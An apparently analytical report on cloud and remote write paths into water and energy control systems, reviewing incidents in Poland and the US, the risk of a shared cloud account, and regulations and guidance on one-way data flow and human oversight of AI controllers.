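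Licence switches are harder to test because they may do nothing for years. In 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. (An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current.) Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled the devices remotely. It said the inverters regularly check their own authorisation, and that the message appeared automatically because the devices lacked the certification needed for sale in the US. Sol-Ark, a US company that sells inverters containing Deye hardware under its own brand, said it had no control over Deye's actions.

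The accounts also differ on the extent of the shutdown. Deye said it affected "a few inverters", all in the US, while *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a report by the technology blog BornCity, names three countries. BornCity also reports that only Deye inverters without an internet connection would continue to work. If that is right, the check depended on something outside the house, and a cloud write path was involved even if no employee triggered the shutdown. If the check used only information stored in the inverter, there was no cloud write path at the time of the shutdown. The first seems more likely, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

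An automatic licence shutdown has the same result for the owner as a deliberate command to stop, but an inventory that lists only commands would miss it. The water company should ask each supplier in writing what the equipment does when a licence expires or a licence server does not respond. The site should not use a dosing controller that stops in either case.

### Modems outside the firewall

A modem with its own SIM card connects a device straight to the mobile network. Its traffic never crosses the company's firewall, so it doesn't appear in the firewall's log, and a scan of the company's internet addresses may miss the modem. In July, CISA (2026) warned that attackers were reaching water utilities through modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators (contractors that assemble control systems from other firms' products). CISA said some of these modems were undocumented, and it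 extended the warning to utilities with mature security programmes.

The attack on a Polish heat and power plant on 29 December 2025 shows how hard such a path can be to notice. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. Intruders shut down its steam turbine and process water treatment system, but the operators restored the plant quickly and customers did not lose heat or electricity. Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the operators at first assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake.

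CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national cyber incident team, traces the attack to a controller with a built-in modem. The controller was on a private mobile network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with power plants. The investigators ruled out their first suspicion, that it was exposed to the internet. The intruders had entered the mobile network from a wind farm, and the network's settings let any connected device contact any other. The grid operator had set rules for the data link at the wind farm but none for administering the router that carried it.

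This case involved a write path from outside the plant, though not from the cloud. Asking only whether the plant was on the internet would not have revealed that path, even with a correct answer. CERT Polska now advises plants to treat a private mobile network like the internet if they can't check or influence its settings. It found that the same misconfiguration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

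In its warning of 30 July 2026, the FBI listed private mobile networks among the ways to protect field equipment. This advice does not conflict with the Polish findings. A private network keeps strangers on the internet away from a controller, but it does not protect the controller from other members of the network unless the operator also isolates the members from each other. A utility that follows only the FBI's advice could therefore have the same weakness found in Poland.

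The water company has to send people to look for such links. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* points out that a radio link may be part of the network's edge even if it is missing from the diagrams. The guidance, from the UK's cyber security agency and partners in six other countries, also tells buyers to ask suppliers to identify every component in a product, because a hidden device can change how the whole plant connects. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), from the sector's information-sharing body, says utilities should contact their integrators themselves and keep their own copies of the controller programs.

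### Commands that return over outgoing connections

The NCSC recommends that equipment inside the plant start every connection. The firewall can then block all incoming connections, and someone scanning the internet will find no open port. If a supplier needs access, the company should use a brokered connection, which ends at an intermediate machine that passes on only what it has checked.

An outgoing connection can still bring changes in, as with the factory that fetches its own models. A device that contacts its maker's server every minute to report its temperature may receive a new setting, or a new control program, in the reply.

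pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) describes how far this can go. Microinverters are small inverters that serve one or a few solar panels. Those made by AP Systems exchange messages with a cloud service, and the security firm Jakkaru found a weakness in how the service identified them. Jakkaru could take complete control of a device, including replacing its firmware. It counted about 100,000 vulnerable devices online and concluded that an attacker could have shut down large numbers of them at once. AP Systems has since fixed the weakness. This was plainly a cloud write path, though the report describes a demonstration by researchers and no actual attack.

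So the inventory needs a column for replies, where engineers record whether the device on each outgoing connection accepts only a receipt or also accepts files, settings and commands. If the supplier can't say, engineers should assume that the device accepts commands.

Suppose the water company's official diagram for one works shows three outside connections: the data export, the delivery of chlorine models and a remote support account. Suppose a survey then finds four more. The chlorine analyser has a modem, the pump maker's monitoring box accepts new settings from the maker, the central console sends out alarm limits, and the operator screens check their licence once a year.

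The next step is to decide whether each connection is worth keeping. NCSC asks for a written business case that covers the purpose and benefit, the acceptable risk, the effect of a compromise and any new dependence on outside services, and names the senior person who accepts the risk. The analyser's modem would probably fail this test, because the works already has another way to export readings. The monitoring box may be useful, but the company could wire it to measure the pump without connecting it to the pump's controls. Where a connection must stay, staff can often keep it switched off except when they need it.

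Engineers also have to trace each path back beyond the first machine. For example, a controller may accept programs only from a technician's laptop, but if that laptop copies its project files from a cloud folder every night, the cloud folder belongs on the list too.

### How a shared cloud changes the risk

The analyser's modem gives access to one works, but the alarm console gives access to all 40, a difference that is lost if a list counts each as one path.

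Suppose each works has its own connection and a 1% chance of compromise per year, independent of the others. Alternatively, suppose all 40 rely on one cloud account, which has a 1% chance of compromise per year and can change every works. The expected number of compromised works is the same. In the first case it is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 per year, and in the second it is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. The other results are very different:

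| Per year | 40 independent connections | One shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised works | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one | 33% | 1% |
| Chance of more than three | 0.07% | 1% |
| Chance of all 40 | 1 in 10⁸⁰ | 1% |

The last figure for independent connections is 0.01 to the 40th power, which is effectively zero. The shared account looks better if judged only by how often incidents happen, with about one a century instead of one every three years.

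But a water company can cope with a failure at one works far more easily than at 40. It can send staff to run the works by hand, bring water in tankers and borrow supply from a neighbouring area. If it has enough people to do this at three works at once, it is about 15 times as likely to be overwhelmed with the shared account. If all 40 fail, it also has no neighbouring works to borrow from.

A professionally run cloud account should be safer than a cabinet at a remote pumping station. If the shared account's risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected number of compromised works falls to 0.04, a tenth of the figure for separate connections. The chance of losing more than three works is then 0.1%, still slightly above the 0.07% for separate connections. To be better on both measures, the shared account has to be about 15 times as safe as a single works. That may be achievable, but the company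 would need evidence for it, and a supplier's certificate is unlikely to include the probability that all customers are compromised at once.

The calculation also makes separate connections look safer than they are, because real sites are seldom independent. Reliability engineers call a fault that affects several units at once a common-cause failure. If only a tenth of each works' 1% annual risk comes from a cause that affects all of them, the chance of losing all 40 in a year is about one in a thousand, rather than one in 10⁸⁰.

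Sites without a common cloud often still share passwords or network set-ups. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers attacks on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on the same day as the attack on the heat plant. It notes that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, which could have let one stolen password open many farms. At some farms, the operator computers had a different administrator password. The intruders tried and failed to break it, and left those computers undamaged. In the US, the FBI found that several water utilities had similar network set-ups from outside contractors, and warned that this could let attackers "multiply successes". One organisation found altered control programs at several of its sites.

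Centralising connections, as NCSC advises, should make a break-in less likely, because one well-kept gateway is easier to monitor and update than a separate remote-access device for each supplier. But if the gateway can make changes at all 40 works, a successful break-in reaches every one of them. The company can centralise monitoring and use the same design everywhere while controlling permission to make changes separately at each works. Separate passwords achieve this only if no central administrator account can reset them all.

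### Intrusions that needed no cloud

In the main attacks so far, the intruders did not need a cloud write path. Within days of the US water attacks of July 2026, the FBI received reports from utilities in at least seven states, including loss of pressure and flooding. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Intruders had changed passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control some of their equipment.

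SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives CISA's count of more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted in July, while Greig later wrote of hundreds of affected water systems in at least 12 states. The two counts may be compatible, since CISA's covers only one month. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported in early August that there had been no widespread disruption to water supplies or treatment.

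The intruders usually got in through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. Greig adds that many of the devices had default passwords or none, and that the utilities had not separated them from other networks. None of these official warnings describes intruders changing the controllers through a cloud service. The FBI's April 2026 advisory attributes an earlier series of similar attacks to a group linked to Iran, but its July warning does not name anyone.

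The attacks on the Polish wind and solar farms followed the same pattern. At every affected farm, CERT Polska found a remote-access device that was open to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. Many devices behind it still had their default passwords. The intruders damaged the equipment that connected the farms to the grid operators, so the operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because generation did not depend on that link. CERT Polska concluded that the intruders could have disrupted generation, but even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

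These cases are evidence against treating the cloud as the main danger. The two cases with an established remote path from a supplier, Ruter's bus and the AP Systems inverters, were tests. A company with money for only one project should therefore take its controllers off the public internet and change the default passwords before it redesigns its model deliveries.

The incident record is weaker evidence that cloud paths are safe. Attackers have little reason to break into a well-guarded cloud service while hundreds of controllers are open to anyone who finds them, and they may turn to shared services once utilities have closed the easier routes. A rare failure that affects all sites at once would also rarely appear in a few years of incident reports, even if it were the larger risk. The AP Systems case shows how such a failure could happen, since a single weakness exposed 100,000 devices.

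### Closed sites and missing patches

Closing every write path also blocks security patches, so known flaws accumulate in the site's equipment. NCSC warns that operators can make even supported products obsolete by choosing not to update them, and it wants companies to treat obsolete equipment as untrusted.

AI makes the delay in patching more dangerous. Marlon Starkloff, Jakkaru's managing director, told pv magazine that compromising the AP Systems inverters took one hour with AI and would have taken about three days without it. The manufacturer estimated that the repair would take roughly three months. In August 2026, NSA (2026) and other agencies warned that attackers were preparing to target Siemens controllers in the US with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. If attackers need hours to exploit a flaw, they have ample time to attack a works that installs patches only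 when a technician visits every 90 days, because a new patch then waits 45 days on average.

Security software can stop an attack, but it needs regular updates, which a cut-off site struggles to get. On the day of the other Polish attacks, intruders tried to destroy data at a larger heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers. Security software on the plant's computers detected the destructive program and blocked it.

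The usual reply is that an attacker must reach a flaw before exploiting it. A controller with an old flaw and no outside connection can be safer than a fully patched one that anybody can contact. Patches would also have done little about default passwords. At the Polish wind and solar farms, some controllers could check whether new firmware carried a valid signature, but nobody had turned the check on. The intruders loaded corrupted firmware and disabled the controllers. CERT Polska adds that the check had a flaw, which only a later version fixed, so the example also supports the case for patching.

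The reply also assumes that the site is unreachable. The staff at the smaller Polish heat plant had no reason to suspect that their turbine was reachable from a wind farm. A company that leaves old flaws and default passwords in a supposedly closed site has no second defence if its inventory is wrong.

Patches can take the same checked route as a model package, so they do not need a permanent connection or a direct line from the cloud to the controller. If staff open that route for four hours a month, it is closed more than 99% of the time. NCSC recommends putting modern, easily replaced equipment at the boundary of the plant, where engineers can patch it without stopping the process. That equipment is exposed to outside networks and needs patching soonest, while the older controllers behind it can wait for planned maintenance. A malicious update could still arrive through the approved route,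 so the company has to check what it lets in.

A site can stay patched without a permanently open connection, but only if the water company has people to do the work. One update window a month at each of 40 works comes to 480 a year, and each time somebody has to test the patches, open the route and close it again. If the company can't staff that, a brokered connection that it maintains properly is safer than a closed works that nobody updates. Surge protection is the exception because its logic is simple and seldom changes. A technician can update it on site, so the company can leave it with no outside connection.

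## Rules that forbid or limit cloud writes

A company may not be free to choose which of its write paths to keep. Nuclear plants and electricity networks are subject to rules limiting what may enter their systems from outside, and several governments restrict suppliers from particular countries. Few of these rules apply to water companies, so they mostly have to decide for themselves how much of them to adopt.

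### An absolute ban that binds nobody

Niedermaier (2026) takes the strictest position in *OT Cloud Connectivity*, a set of teaching notes on industrial security: "any data flow from cloud into OT control systems is unacceptable", with "no exceptions". Under this rule, a company should reject or redesign any project that needs the cloud to control equipment. Data may still flow out, so the cloud can store old readings, compare sites and predict equipment failures.

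The ban covers setpoints and configuration data as well as commands. A model's weights determine what a learned controller does, so they are effectively configuration data. Read literally, the rule would stop the water company from using a cloud-trained chlorine model, even if a technician carried it in on a disk, and the company would lose the benefit of pooled data.

Such a rule is easy to audit because anything coming in from the cloud is a violation, so an inspector doesn't need to judge how well somebody checked it. The rule's weak point is patching, since Niedermaier wants prompt patches for the gateway, which stands outside the control network, but does not explain how the controllers behind it get theirs. The notes, written with AI assistance, support the ban with general reasons, such as stolen cloud passwords, rather than incidents or calculations. This is one expert's position,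 and even the nuclear industry's rules are less strict.

### US nuclear plants

The binding rule for existing US reactors, section 73.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, requires operators to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness from cyber attack, but does not specify how. Regulatory Guide 5.71, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes methods that the agency's staff accept as meeting the regulation, according to NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), the notice that issued the guide's current revision.

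NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the draft of that revision, contains the clauses on one-way flow. It divides a plant into five security levels, numbered in the reverse order of the Purdue levels. Level 4 is the innermost and holds the equipment for safety and security. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers that hardware such as data diodes enforce this. At least two one-way barriers would therefore separate a cloud service from the safety equipment.

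The draft also contains a clause that seems to weaken this. It tells operators to refuse communications that start at a lower level and go to a critical device at a higher one, unless they can supply a full justification and a risk analysis. Such exceptions should be unnecessary if nothing may flow inward. They probably concern critical devices farther out, which the two one-way boundaries do not protect, but the draft does not state this explicitly.

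The NRC still accepts updates to equipment behind a data diode if the operator uses several different measures to ensure that they contain no known malware and that nobody altered them on the way. A cloud-trained model could presumably enter the same way. But a model trained on falsified data would pass both checks, since its file would be intact and free of malware, so someone would also have to test the model's behaviour.

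The NRC does not consider a data diode sufficient protection. Its draft lists the supply chain, portable media and devices, wireless links, and physical access to the equipment as ways around one. Under the draft, operators should also protect a device with no data connections as diligently as a connected one, because someone may plug in an infected disk or a part with a forgotten radio.

The draft states that compliance with regulatory guides "is not required", and an operator may propose another method that gives adequate protection. But each operator must have a cyber security plan, which becomes a condition of its licence once the NRC approves it, so a plant whose approved plan includes one-way flow must implement it.

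In 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency's cyber rule also covers equipment outside the reactor systems, such as parts of the turbine side, if it bears on radiological safety. Until then, the federal energy regulator's cyber rules had covered that equipment. So a turbine controller at a nuclear plant may fall under the nuclear rule, while the same controller at a gas plant falls under the looser grid standards.

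According to an NRC summary, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards wanted one-way links considered earlier, by applying the guide when the NRC certifies a reactor's design. The committee called it "too late" to address the cyber security of the reactor's data links when the operator applies for an operating licence. The water company faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, because it is much easier to refuse a pump controller that needs its maker's cloud than to rebuild it after buying it.

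For newer reactor types, the NRC has moved away from one architecture for everyone. Regulatory Guide 5.96, which the NRC issued in March 2026, applies to plants licensed under a new set of rules called Part 53. The operator starts with the possible harm and works through up to three stages:

1. Could a cyber attack cause a radioactive release above the dose limits, or disable the plant's physical security? If the plant's design and guards already prevent both, the analysis ends there.
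2. If they do not, can the operator remove the attacker's access with simple, fixed measures? The guide's examples are data diodes and a ban on wireless equipment.
3. For whatever remains, which active defences does each system need, such as software that detects an intrusion?

A small reactor that could not exceed the dose limits even if every computer ran hostile software might therefore need no diode. The owner could still lose a lot of money through a cloud write path, but the regulation does not address financial loss. The guide also warns against trusting non-digital equipment too readily. A tampered digital calibration tool could set an analogue safety device wrongly, which makes the tool an indirect write path.

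In June 2026, the NRC proposed in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) to extend this choice between the traditional and graded cyber rules to new applicants under the older licensing rules. The proposal would also cut about 19% of the security controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71. The NRC says the cut shifts attention from general cyber hygiene to safety and security, and does not mention the one-way boundaries.

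According to the same document, no operator had ever filed a report under the special rule for cyber events at reactors. Operators used the ordinary safety and security reporting channels instead, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how many attacks occurred or whether the one-way boundaries prevented any.

### China's power networks

China applies a similar idea to its whole electricity industry. The *Regulations on the Security Protection of Power Monitoring Systems* (2024) legally bind all operators of such systems and the firms that design, build, install and commission them. The current version took effect in January 2025.

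The regulations divide an operator's computers into a production control zone (Zones I and II) and a management information zone (Zones III and IV). Software that monitors and controls power equipment in real time belongs in Zone I. Software that works closely with Zone I software and strongly affects supply, but doesn't directly control anything, needs at least Zone II protection. Analysis and decision support software needs at least Zone III protection, and all other software needs at least Zone IV protection. The regulations follow four principles: separate zones, dedicated networks, "horizontal isolation" between the control and management sides, and "vertical authentication" between control centres and the plants below them.

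Horizontal isolation relies on special one-way devices between the control zone and the management zone. Outward devices carry readings to the management zone. Inward devices check the signatures and contents of files from the management zone and pass on those that are acceptable. The US nuclear architecture differs mainly in having no standing inward channel across its inner boundaries. A Chinese power company could train a model on the management side and deliver it through an inward device, provided the model's file format passes the checks.

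One-way isolation devices need upkeep. *Design and Application of Security Hardening Middleware for Power-Specific Horizontal One-Way Isolation Devices* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software to help power plants upgrade them. The software is meant to address hardware failures, incompatibility with the plants' other programs, and unencrypted communication, among other problems. It also corrects file formats, which suggests that getting ordinary files through the barrier takes some work.

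China's regulations restrict control commands by network and sender, regardless of distance. Under the "vertical" principle, a grid control centre may send commands to a power station if they travel over the dedicated network and both ends prove their identity. A dispatcher hundreds of kilometres away can therefore change a plant's output, but a public cloud service cannot, because it fails both the network and sender requirements.

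China's National Development and Reform Commission says in its *Explanatory Note on the Draft Revision* that the original rules date from 2014, and that one reason for revising them is the growth of renewable energy, with its new kinds of business and operation. Solar and wind farms are numerous, scattered and often unstaffed, so their owners have good reasons to want remote control, but the commission still kept all four principles.

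### North American grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's critical infrastructure protection standards (NERC CIP) restrict connections but do not prescribe their direction. They become legally binding in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them, and a violation can bring a fine of more than a million dollars a day. They apply to the owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and its larger power stations, with the strictest requirements for the most critical equipment.

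For that equipment, the owner must draw an "electronic security perimeter", document a reason for every kind of traffic that may cross it in either direction, and block all other traffic. Anyone who logs in from outside must go through an intermediate machine, with encryption and a second proof of identity. The owner must also be able to see when a supplier is connected and cut the connection. Within these limits, a setpoint may come from outside.

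The way the standards define equipment also makes it hard to use the cloud. They cover any device whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The owner must list each such device, control who can physically reach it and check those people's backgrounds. A cloud provider runs its customers' programs on shared machines and moves the programs between machines as needed, so the owner cannot identify the device or control who enters the room where it is kept. Niedermaier describes the effect as extending the security perimeter to the cloud connection. No clause bans a cloud service from controlling important grid equipment, but an owner who used one would have great difficulty proving compliance.

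The 15 minutes refer to how quickly harm follows once a decision takes effect, not how often a system makes decisions. If the water company's pumping schedule were subject to such a test, calculating it hourly would not put it out of scope, because a false schedule could switch off the wrong pumps as soon as it took effect.

Since 2024, revised NERC standards have given utilities a clearer way to store sensitive information about grid systems with a cloud provider. Running those systems in the cloud is a harder problem, and NERC has a separate project, 2023-09, to write requirements for third-party cloud services. Supporters of allowing it argue that a large provider may protect its computers better than a small utility can, and that suppliers are moving their products to the cloud anyway. Critics object that the owner would give up direct control of the equipment and rely on a provider's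 certificates and promises.

### IEC 62443-3-3 and "island mode"

IEC 62443-3-3 is an international standard for the security of industrial control systems, published in 2013. Nobody has to follow it unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, but buyers often write it into tenders. It does not forbid cloud writes. Its relevant clause, on the boundary around a group of equipment, asks for more as the chosen security level rises from 1 to 4:

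- At level 1, the system must monitor and control communications at the boundary.
- At level 2, it must also refuse all traffic by default and allow only listed exceptions.
- At level 3 and above, it must also be able to stop all communication across the boundary, which the standard calls island mode. And if the boundary protection itself breaks down, communication must stop as well, a requirement known as "fail close".

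Island mode is the ability to cut the connection, so a plant that has it can accept setpoints from the cloud all year and still comply. The clause also covers only communication, so a works whose chlorine dosing stopped as soon as the link went down could still satisfy it. The CI Fortify guidance, in which governments advise operators to prepare for working in isolation, comes closer to what the water company needs.

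"Fail close" makes the gap more serious because a firewall failure cuts the site off from the cloud even when no one has decided to isolate it. Any process that depends on the cloud therefore also depends on the firewall working.

Buyers also have to check which product a certificate covers. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, part of the documentation for a supervisory control program, lists the boundary requirements in the related standard for individual components. It marks island mode, refusal by default and fail close as "Not Applicable", which is reasonable because those requirements apply to network devices and WinCC OA is software. Buying certified control software therefore doesn't assure a water company that it can isolate its works. The company also needs the evidence for the firewall or gateway, and for the system as a whole.

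### The joint principles on AI

Unlike the rules above, the joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 deals specifically with AI. It comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether they need it at all, establish who is responsible for it and how to test it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Four pieces of advice within these principles apply directly to cloud writes.

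The agencies advise operators to push data out without leaving a permanent way in, though they also allow brokered connections. Where data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that logs what passes through. They suggest sending only the features or summaries that the AI needs. They also advise operators to ask whether a supplier's product can run on site or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. NCSC's connectivity principles, also advisory, cover the network side in more depth.

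**Limited control without a human in the loop.** The agencies say operators should "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They worry that problems can grow before operators notice them. They also cite delay, which makes more sense as a warning against putting a slow AI system in charge of a fast process than as a reason to involve a person, since waiting for a person slows the response.

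How much a person can be involved depends on the number of decisions. The water company's chlorine controllers make 11,520 decisions a day across 40 works. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take 96 hours a day, or twelve full shifts, and the reviewers would soon approve everything without looking. Checking the 960 pumping schedules for two minutes each would take 32 hours, or four shifts, which is expensive but possible.

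The guidance also allows options between these extremes. Where AI is actively changing the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes in the state of the process to decide when a person steps in. An operator at the water company might see only the doses that fall far outside the usual range, or the hours in which a second chlorine analyser disagrees with the first.

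Any process that uses AI should be able to go back to traditional automation or manual operation. The agencies want operators to set thresholds for this in advance, such as a level of performance below which the plant stops using the AI. They also want the plant's safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

A manual fallback works only if someone still knows how to operate the plant. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose this skill, and recommend training them to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses, extra temperature and vibration sensors, and voltage readings.

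The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can produce false but plausible information. This is the firmest sentence in the document, though it is still hedged. The advice applies even if the model runs on site, because it concerns what the model decides. It doesn't rule out using a language model to search maintenance records or draft a report.

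The guidance imposes no requirements, and its disclaimer describes every action taken under it as voluntary. A supplier may advertise a product as "compliant" with the principles, but no authority certifies this, and an operator who ignores the principles breaks no law by doing so. The principles may still matter after an accident, when a court or an insurer asks what a careful operator would have done.

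The joint principles also restrict the cloud less than they first appear to. The agencies tell operators to update their models regularly and refine them with new plant data, which requires some way to bring a model in. The principles and Niedermaier's rule both oppose a permanent inbound connection, but only the principles allow an occasional model package. The principles urge caution about live setpoints, which Niedermaier's rule forbids.

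The guidance gives the least detail on learned controllers that act by themselves, the case that matters most here. Both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, in which the AI recommends when to service a machine, and one of these systems can read plant data but cannot change anything. The agencies acknowledge part of the problem, noting that international AI standards mostly address office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards industrial plants require.

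### Rules about the supplier's country

A second group of rules restricts who may supply or access the equipment, regardless of which way data flows. The broadest is a US executive order of August 2026 on the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the grid. The order addresses supply chain risks from designated foreign adversaries, according to *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. It concerns the use of their equipment in grid facilities generally, so it can apply to a device with no outside connection.

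Article 73-3 of Lithuania's electricity law bans remote access to the controls of solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kilowatts by suppliers from countries that Lithuania considers a threat to national security, including China. The ban has applied to new plants since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026. An owner may keep a Chinese inverter if its maker can no longer access the controls, and a Lithuanian service company may operate it remotely.

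The legal threshold exempts the systems on ordinary houses, but a single manufacturer's cloud may be able to switch off ten thousand of them. At 10 kilowatts each, those systems would total 100 megawatts, a thousand times the threshold. The flaw in AP Systems' cloud service created this kind of risk.

Texas has a comparable law, the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021, which Morgan Lewis describes as focused mainly on remote access and less far-reaching than the federal order. The law bars businesses from making critical infrastructure contracts that would give such access to companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, unless the owner specifically allows the access for warranty and product support. Software updates and diagnostics are often provided as part of such support, so the exception could cover the kind of connection that Ruter found on its Chinese bus.

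The European Commission's 2026 measure is milder still. It withholds EU funding from projects that use inverters the Commission regards as high-risk, but developers can still install them in projects built without EU money.

CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that a foreign supplier is subject to its own government's laws and may have to follow orders that conflict with the customer's interests. Good passwords cannot remove this danger, so these rules address it. A rule on equipment can also catch a device built to fail on a certain date, which a data diode misses because the device needs no signal to fail.

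But these country rules all still allow a domestic cloud to write. If the water company let a domestic provider set every chlorine dose, it would satisfy a law like Lithuania's. An intruder anywhere in the world who stole that provider's password could then change the doses. Depending on their wording, country rules can also miss a foreign company that makes products for a local brand, as Deye does for Sol-Ark.

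A rule on the direction of data flow stops cloud writes from a domestic provider, a foreign manufacturer or a thief, as long as nobody finds a way around the barrier. For a company worried about cloud writes, this is more useful than a rule on the supplier's country, though it is also reasonable to check the country when buying equipment. The table lists the rules on direction and control first, then those on country, with the strictest at the top of each group.

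| Rule | Who is bound | What it forbids or limits | What it still allows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niedermaier's "Absolute Rule" | Nobody | Any data from the cloud into control systems | Data out for monitoring | One expert's advice |
| US nuclear guide 5.71 | US reactors whose approved plans adopt it | Data flow into the two innermost levels | Data out; checked updates | Guidance; a licence condition once in an approved plan |
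| China's power regulations | Power system operators and their contractors | Open links between management and control zones | Checked files through inward devices; commands from grid control centres | Law |
| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of the North American high-voltage grid | Undocumented traffic and uncontrolled remote access | Justified connections in both directions | Mandatory standard |
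| IEC 62443-3-3 | Those who adopt it or sign a contract requiring it | Traffic outside the listed exceptions, from level 2 | Cloud writes, if the site can cut the link (level 3 and above) | Voluntary standard |
| Joint principles on AI in OT | Nobody | Advises against standing inbound access, unsupervised AI control and safety decisions by language models | Model updates; AI control with human intervention points and a fallback | Government advice |
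| US bulk-power order | The US high-voltage grid | Use of equipment from designated foreign adversaries | Writes by a domestic cloud | Executive order |
| Lithuania's Article 73-3 | Solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kW | Remote access by suppliers from listed countries | Their hardware without remote access; domestic remote control | Law |
| Texas infrastructure act | Businesses contracting for critical infrastructure in Texas | Access for companies tied to four countries | Approved warranty and support access; domestic remote control | Law |
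| European Commission funding bar | Projects seeking EU money | Inverters regarded as high-risk | The same inverters without EU money | Funding condition |

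## Letting the cloud set targets within local limits

The strictest rules forbid all writes from the cloud. A company not bound by such rules can let the cloud send slowly changing targets and have a computer at the site check each one before acting on it. The water company could accept its hourly pumping schedule from the cloud, while each works kept its own limits, which the cloud could not change.

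### Cooling controlled from the cloud

Google's data centres are the best-known example. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a program that recommended cooling settings, which staff then carried out by hand. The staff found this too laborious, so the companies let the program act directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

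1. The cloud program collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards actions that would break its safety limits or whose effects it cannot predict confidently. It then picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a separate set of limits and carries them out.

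Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the plant then goes back to its on-site rules. If the program breaks a safety limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state.

Google reported that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% lower at launch and about 30% lower nine months later. It compared these results with past performance, so other changes at the data centres may account for part of the gain. Google kept the program within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

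*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment with a fairer comparison. A similar program controlled cooling on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, alternating daily with rules written by Trane, a maker of building management systems. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and ignored the first two hours after each switch. Under the program, cooling used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building, even though Trane had tuned its rules beforehand. The local management system checked every action and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

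These savings are more credible than the 30%, but each test lasted only three months. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the tests as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. The tests also don't show that the program had to run in the cloud. Luo and colleagues' model had 62 inputs and about 10,000 training examples from a month of operation, which an ordinary on-site computer could probably have handled.

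### Batteries and solar panels run as one fleet

The case for using the cloud is stronger for fleets of batteries and solar panels, because they need information that is only available off site. A home battery can measure its own charge and the voltage at its connection, but it can't detect an overloaded power line across town. An operator with a view of the whole network can have thousands of batteries charge when solar power is plentiful and discharge when it is scarce.

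Australian network companies already send limits to rooftop solar systems. Ausgrid's *NSW ACT Utility interconnection handbook* describes signals that temporarily restrict solar output in an emergency to reduce the risk of a blackout. The communication standard used for these signals also supports flexible export limits, which let customers send more power to the grid than a fixed limit would.

The inverter also needs a limit to follow when it has no current instruction. *Inverter OEM Validation Test Procedure* (2024), from Jemena, another Australian network company, tests both a default export limit of 0.5 kilowatts and a temporary limit that overrides it. If the default is low, the customer can export more while the connection works, and loses some income when it fails, but the network isn't overloaded.

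### Verification of request

Chemical plants have many more settings than a rooftop inverter, and a wrong setting can do much more damage. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry, has therefore designed a general way to check outside requests. In the NAMUR Open Architecture, data leaves the plant through a data diode, and changes may enter only through a separate system called verification of request, which is covered by recommendation NE 178.

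The sender requests a result, such as a new motor speed in one unit, and the plant's system works out which control parameters to change. According to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*, the sender receives the status of its request but no information about the plant's internal design. Withholding this information also makes it harder for an intruder to discover the limits by trial and error, although a simple reply of "refused" still reveals something about them.

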